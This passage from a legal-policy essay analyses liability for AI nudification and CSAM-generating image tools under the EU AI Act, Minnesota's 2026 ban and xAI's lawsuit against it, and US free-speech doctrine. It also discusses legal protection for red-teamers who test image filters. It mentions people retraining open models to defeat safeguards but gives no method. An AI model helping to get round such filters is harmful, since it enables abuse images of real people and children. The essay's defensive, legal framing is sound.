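That argument matters only if D is an "AI system", because the new prohibitions cover only systems. The adapter in System E raised the same difficulty. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Open Future (2025) quotes in its response to a Commission consultation, favours D's developer because it says such a model "can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications". The European Parliament and Council evidently knew the difference when they wrote only "AI system" in the prohibitions, because in the same 2026 Regulation they rewrote Article 25(4) to list "AI system" and "AI model" separately.

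Recital 12 mentions open-source releases, but this does not show that the ban covers bare models. Some developers publish complete open-source programs with an interface, and Article 2(12) of the Act does not exempt such systems from the prohibitions, so the recital could refer to those. A regulator could instead rely on *VanDerStok*, in which Gorsuch reasoned that the name of a manufactured object can cover an unfinished one, as when an author calls an incomplete manuscript a novel. By that reasoning, weights published with instructions and sample code might already be a system. The argument is weaker in EU law, which has a separate word for the unfinished thing.

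The ban therefore probably does not cover D if its developer uploads only the weights. It does cover a download with a ready-to-run interface, or a demonstration website that the developer runs. Awkwardly, this means that a developer who packages D with an interface and a filter has to show that the filter is adequate, while one who publishes only the weights may not have to show anything. Shultz and colleagues want the EU to extend the ban to the misuse of open-weight models.

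The Act's separate duties for general-purpose models offer little help. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, developers can be exempt from some of these duties if they release a model under an open-source licence, make no money from it and publish its parameters. The English offence, section 66I, can cover a bare file, but D's developer would not normally be liable, because a reasonable person would not normally consider D to be supplied for use as a generator of intimate images.

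### Open release and developer liability

Few people can afford to train a large image model, so most research on how these models work depends on somebody releasing one. The experiments on filtering and resistance to retraining used open models or published designs. Open weights also spread control of the technology beyond a handful of companies and let people edit private photographs without sending them to anyone. Keeping a model closed does not guarantee safety, as Grok's image editing showed. Kamachee and colleagues, who are critical of many developers, accept that open-weight models are not necessarily harmful on balance.

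Liability could also be hard to limit. A developer might be liable for an adapter that a stranger trained years later on pictures the developer had never seen. Large companies could insure against that risk or keep their models closed, but a university group might stop publishing. Staged release is also harder for small developers, who may not have the money to run a public service first.

The first reason to hold developers liable is that they can make some choices more easily than anyone else. Only they can filter the original training data, and a few developers supply most of the market. Kamachee and colleagues searched Civitai and an archive of its files for variants of ten open video model families. One family, Wan, accounted for 62% of the sexual variants they found and 41% of the non-sexual ones. Alibaba, its developer, reported filtering inappropriate content but gave no details,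 so outsiders can't tell whether the filter was weak or users overcame it with further training.

Without liability, a developer may lose users by being careful, as Stability AI seems to have done with version 2.0. Developers sometimes argue that a rival will release an unprotected model anyway. Kamachee and colleagues answer that imperfect barriers still help, and cite a finding that removing pirated links from search results raised legal sales by 11–14%. The comparison is inexact, because a pirate can buy the film instead, while someone who wants a fake nude image of a colleague has no lawful substitute. Still, some would give up, and the break-even figures show that a fairly small number could be enough.

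The Arkansas law on image technology without reasonable safeguards covers both models and systems, so D's developer could be a defendant once somebody misused D. A court would then have to decide which safeguards are reasonable for a product that its maker no longer controls.

The two sides disagree less about what should happen before a model's release than after it. A developer can release a model openly and still check its training data and test how the model behaves after adaptation. Filtering out nudity can make a model less useful to artists and medical illustrators, so a developer should be able to justify a narrower filter. But a developer that took no such precautions has a weak claim to protection, especially if it is a company earning money from the model. A developer that took precautions and kept a record of them should not be liable for an adapter that somebody else made to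 defeat them.

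## Free speech, vagueness and exemptions for testing

A law that makes developers responsible for the weights they release restricts what people may publish. In the United States, such a law must comply with the constitutional guarantee of free speech and the rule against vague laws, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights sets similar limits. Bans on tools also create a problem for people who test safeguards, because a test that gets past them can produce an illegal image.

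### Why "designed or marketed for use" was clear enough

In 1978 the Illinois village of Hoffman Estates began requiring a licence to sell any item "designed or marketed for use with illegal cannabis or drugs". Flipside, a shop that sold records and novelties as well as pipes and rolling papers, sued before the village had enforced the rule against it. The shop argued that no shopkeeper could tell which goods needed a licence, but the Supreme Court disagreed in *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982).

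A law is unconstitutionally vague if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives officials so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. In Hoffman Estates v. Flipside, the Supreme Court read "designed for use" as referring to features the manufacturer gave an item, and "marketed for use" as referring to how a retailer deliberately displayed and sold it. Flipside had put drug magazines and a guide to growing marijuana close to its pipes, so it had little basis for claiming that the wording was unclear.

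The marketing wording also required intent, because a retailer can hardly market goods "for" a use without intending that use. This made the rule fairer, since a retailer was unlikely to break it by accident. The justices tolerated some remaining uncertainty because the village was regulating business and could impose only modest fines. They said they would expect more clarity from a law that threatened free speech, so how precise a ban on software must be depends partly on whether software counts as speech.

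A ban on any software capable of undressing people in photographs would have neither of the features that saved the village's rule. Even if its words were clear, a provider could not tell whether its model complied, because nobody can check the output of every possible prompt before release. Almost every good image model would violate the ban, so officials would in effect choose whom to punish. The ban would also cover tools that people use mainly for lawful expression, a separate ground for striking it down known as overbreadth. Germany's Constitutional Court avoided similar difficulties by reading the hacking-tools offence as requiring a criminal purpose.

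### Software as speech

In the 1990s the US government told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student, that he needed an arms-export licence to publish an encryption program. A federal appeals panel sided with him in *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), reasoning that programmers exchange ideas in source code (the human-readable text of a program) much as mathematicians do in equations. The judges limited their ruling to source code and stressed that they were not treating all software as expression. Their reasoning is influential, but the ruling is not binding precedent. The full court cancelled it by agreeing to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its export rules before any rehearing took place.

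In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court upheld an order against posting DeCSS, a program that decrypted DVDs. The judges accepted that even machine-readable code can be speech. But Congress had regulated the program's ability to unlock discs, not the ideas a programmer might get from reading the code. The judges therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve a substantial government interest without restricting substantially more speech than necessary.

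Later courts have reasoned similarly. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) cites a 2024 decision that compared selling circumvention tools to selling lock picks for burgling bookshops. It also cites a 2026 decision that computer code for 3D-printed guns was not expressive.

Written instructions are harder to regulate than code because they work only by informing a reader. In 1993 a contract killer in Maryland murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse, following advice from *Hit Man*, a manual published by Paladin Enterprises. Relatives sued Paladin, and the appeals court held in *Rice v. Paladin* (1997) that free speech did not protect a publisher who gave detailed instructions for murder while intending to help murderers. Paladin, which later settled, had conceded that intent for the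 purposes of the motion, as few defendants would. The judges said that foreseeing misuse would not normally be enough on its own to remove free speech protection.

These cases apply differently to a website, a set of weights and an adapter. System A, the undressing website, is a service, so closing it does not stop anybody from publishing code. Its operator might argue that the pictures are speech, but fake nude images made without consent have a weak claim to protection. The site's advertising has an even weaker claim where making the images is illegal, because governments may ban offers of an illegal transaction.

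The weights of System D, the open-weight general model, are a harder case. Nobody wrote them by hand or can read them as a programmer reads source code, so *Bernstein*'s reasoning fits them poorly. *Corley* fits better, since weights perform a function that a legislature can regulate. But people use D mostly to make lawful pictures, and researchers publish weights so that others can check their work. A ban on publishing D would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny because it would burden so much lawful expression, far more than a duty to test the model before release would.

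System E, the adapter for sexual images of one real woman, is also a file of numbers, but banning it would restrict very little lawful speech. *Rice* matters mainly for the text on the adapter's upload page. If the uploader explains how to make illegal images of the woman and plainly wants readers to do so, the explanation could support liability. A researcher who publishes a general guide to training adapters, knowing that a few readers will abuse it, should remain protected.

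### Minnesota's ban on nudification

Minnesota's 2026 law is a useful test case because it is close to a rule about capability. Lawmakers approved it by 197 votes to 1, and it became law on 7 May, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026). The law took effect on 1 August.

The Minnesota Legislature's *CHAPTER 72--H.F.No. 1606* prohibits anyone who owns or controls a website, program or other service from letting users "nudify" pictures with it or nudifying pictures on their behalf. Nobody may advertise a service that does either. To nudify means to show an intimate part that was not in the original picture of an identifiable person, realistically enough for a reasonable person to believe it belongs to the person pictured. Each unlawful access, download or use can bring a civil penalty of up to $500,000.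 The person shown can sue for up to three times their losses, plus punitive damages.

The law exempts only services that require a user's technical skill, defined as "substantial application of individualized technological or artistic skill and judgment". This protects software in which a retoucher paints a body by hand. The law does not exempt general systems with safeguards, pictures made with consent, or providers who did not know what a user was doing.

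The provider of System B, the general editor with tested safeguards, could therefore face heavy penalties. The editor in the earlier example let through 300 abusive images a month despite its safeguards. If Minnesota users made five of those, the maximum penalty would be $2.5 million a month. A court might decide that a provider does not "allow" what it has tried hard to prevent, but the law does not define the word.

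### xAI's challenge

xAI sued on 27 July. The trial judge refused to suspend the law on 31 July and again on 4 September, mainly because of the company's delay. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*, a page that tracks the case, notes that his September ruling did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win on the constitutional question. The US Justice Department had meanwhile filed in support of the company, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports.

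On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, put the law on hold during the appeal, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026), citing CBS, notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. The pause therefore reveals little about how the judges will eventually rule.

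The first dispute is over what the law regulates. The state says the law regulates a tool's function, as in *Corley*, so intermediate scrutiny applies. xAI says it regulates the content of pictures. If so, strict scrutiny applies, and the state must show that it chose the least restrictive way to serve a compelling interest. xAI seems to have the better argument. The ban on DeCSS applied whatever film was on the disc, but deciding whether an edit breaks Minnesota's law requires looking at what the picture shows. The state replies that courts have treated some laws as content-neutral even though officials had to examine the speech to apply them, and that this law targets a harm rather than an idea.

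xAI also argues that the law covers too much. "Intimate part" has the meaning it has in Minnesota's sexual offences law, which includes the inner thigh, and the state's lawyers accept that the ban covers an edit that puts a fully dressed person in a Speedo. xAI objects to the lack of exceptions for consent and for political, artistic or medical images, and gives the example of a satirical picture of a politician as a shirtless strongman. The state answers that people can make lawful pictures in other ways. An adult who wants a nude picture of herself can take one, and a satirist can use Photoshop. It adds that parody is exempt because the law covers only pictures that people would believe.

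The answer about consent works for most private pictures but not for all medical ones. A patient considering breast surgery may want a realistic preview of the result, which cannot be photographed beforehand. The answer about parody is also too simple, since a convincing picture can still be satire if its caption makes the joke obvious.

xAI's objection to strict liability, meaning liability without proof of knowledge or intent, is its strongest. It says the law punishes even companies that forbid nudification and enforce the rule. The state points to xAI's own figures for 2026, which include 50,000 suspended accounts and more than 70,000 reports to the national clearinghouse for missing and exploited children. Those figures show that xAI knew its tool was attracting abuse, but the law would apply equally to a provider that knew nothing. Kosseff (2026), in *Musk’s Minnesota Deepfake Fight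 Could Define AI’s First Amendment*, expects that the appeal may settle what state of mind AI companies need for liability.

The state also has good arguments. Because xAI is challenging the whole law rather than one use of it, it must show that the law's unconstitutional applications are substantial compared with its legitimate ones. That is difficult because applying the law to CSAM is plainly legitimate. The state also argues that xAI cannot speak for users who want to make these images, because xAI bans and sues them.

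xAI points to existing laws against sharing such images as a less restrictive alternative. But these usually help only after somebody has found the picture, and more than half of victims do not know who made it, according to testimony the state cites. One woman told legislators that a friend of 20 years had used a photograph from her private Facebook account to make sexual images of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women. That is persuasive evidence for acting against tools as well as users, though it does not explain why a provider with good safeguards should be liable.

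### The EU's justification under its Charter

In recital 14 of the 2026 Regulation, the European Parliament and Council acknowledge that the new prohibitions interfere with freedom of expression and the freedom to conduct a business, which Articles 11 and 16 of the Charter protect. Under Article 52 of the Charter, any limit on these rights must have a basis in law, respect the essence of the right and be proportionate to a legitimate aim. The lawmakers defend the prohibitions as protecting other rights, including human dignity, private life, data protection, equality between women and men, and the rights of the child.

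It argues that the bans are proportionate because they are "closely tailored". The bans on intimate material cover only realistic images of identifiable people made without consent, and they cover edits only if these increase nudity or explicitness. Providers of systems with other purposes need only reasonable and adequate safeguards. Minnesota's law shares some of these limits but lacks the most important ones.

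| | Minnesota | EU ban on intimate material |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic image of an identifiable person | Required | Required |
| Edit that puts a dressed person in swimwear | Can break the law | Lawful if intimate parts stay hidden |
| Explicit consent of the person shown | No exemption | Makes the image lawful |
| General system with good safeguards | No exemption | Lawful |
| Output that takes skill or technical work | Exempt if it needs the user's technical skill | Outside the ban on general systems if it needs significant technical modification |

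A recital is only the lawmakers' own justification for their law, and the Court of Justice can disagree with it. The most likely challenge is that "reasonable and adequate" is too vague. That objection would help the provider of C, the general editor without safeguards, as little as it helped Flipside. The EU's position on breadth is much stronger than Minnesota's, and xAI can cite the EU text as a practical example of a less restrictive law.

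### Why testers need protection

A provider has to test its safeguards to show that they work. If a tester sends 1,000 requests for CSAM and the filter fails 3% of the time, the test creates about 30 illegal images. Making even one can be a crime. When the UK government announced a change in the law in November 2025, it said that existing criminal liability meant "developers can't carry out safety testing on AI models" (*New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source*). Creţu and colleagues avoided the problem by testing a harmless substitute, but that test cannot show how often a real filter fails.

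Under the EU's recital 13, the ban on CSAM systems should not prevent activity that has a "without right" defence under national law, meaning that the person had a lawful reason to do something otherwise criminal. Its examples are police work and legitimate red-teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) to check whether a system complies with the ban.

The protection in Recital 13 depends on national criminal law, so a tester in a country without a suitable defence could still face prosecution. It also mentions only tests of compliance, so a university group studying how models learn to combine concepts, with no particular product to assess, would have a weaker claim to it. The recital does not cover adult images either, but testers can work with photographs of adults who have explicitly consented.

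UK ministers proposed authorising testers in advance, through an amendment to the bill that became the Crime and Policing Act. They would designate AI developers and child-protection charities, such as the Internet Watch Foundation. Those testers could also check a model's protections against extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images, and an expert group would help design safeguards against leaks. A designated tester would know its legal position before starting work, which is better than relying on a defence in court. The arrangement would exclude anyone without a designation, probably including many academics, journalists and volunteers who work on open models, and these groups are often the most willing to publish embarrassing results.

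The ordinary UK defences do not clearly fill that gap. For people accused over a CSAM image-generator, the defences in the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* include preventing crime and assisting Ofcom, but not research. A developer that tests its own product to stop offenders using it can reasonably argue that it is preventing crime. A researcher measuring whether data filtering works could make the same argument less confidently, and would have to make it as a defendant in a criminal case.

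That defence also covers only the generator. Making an indecent image of a child is a separate offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978. That Act has its own crime-prevention defence, but the accused must prove that making the image was necessary. A researcher who could have used a harmless substitute might struggle to prove that.

In England, a researcher who builds an undressing tool to study it could rely on the reasonable-steps defence for images of adults if she keeps the tool on a secure machine and uses only volunteers' photographs. Minnesota's law has no equivalent defence, so a provider that hired testers to attack its own filter, using pictures of consenting volunteers, could in theory owe up to $500,000 for each successful attack.
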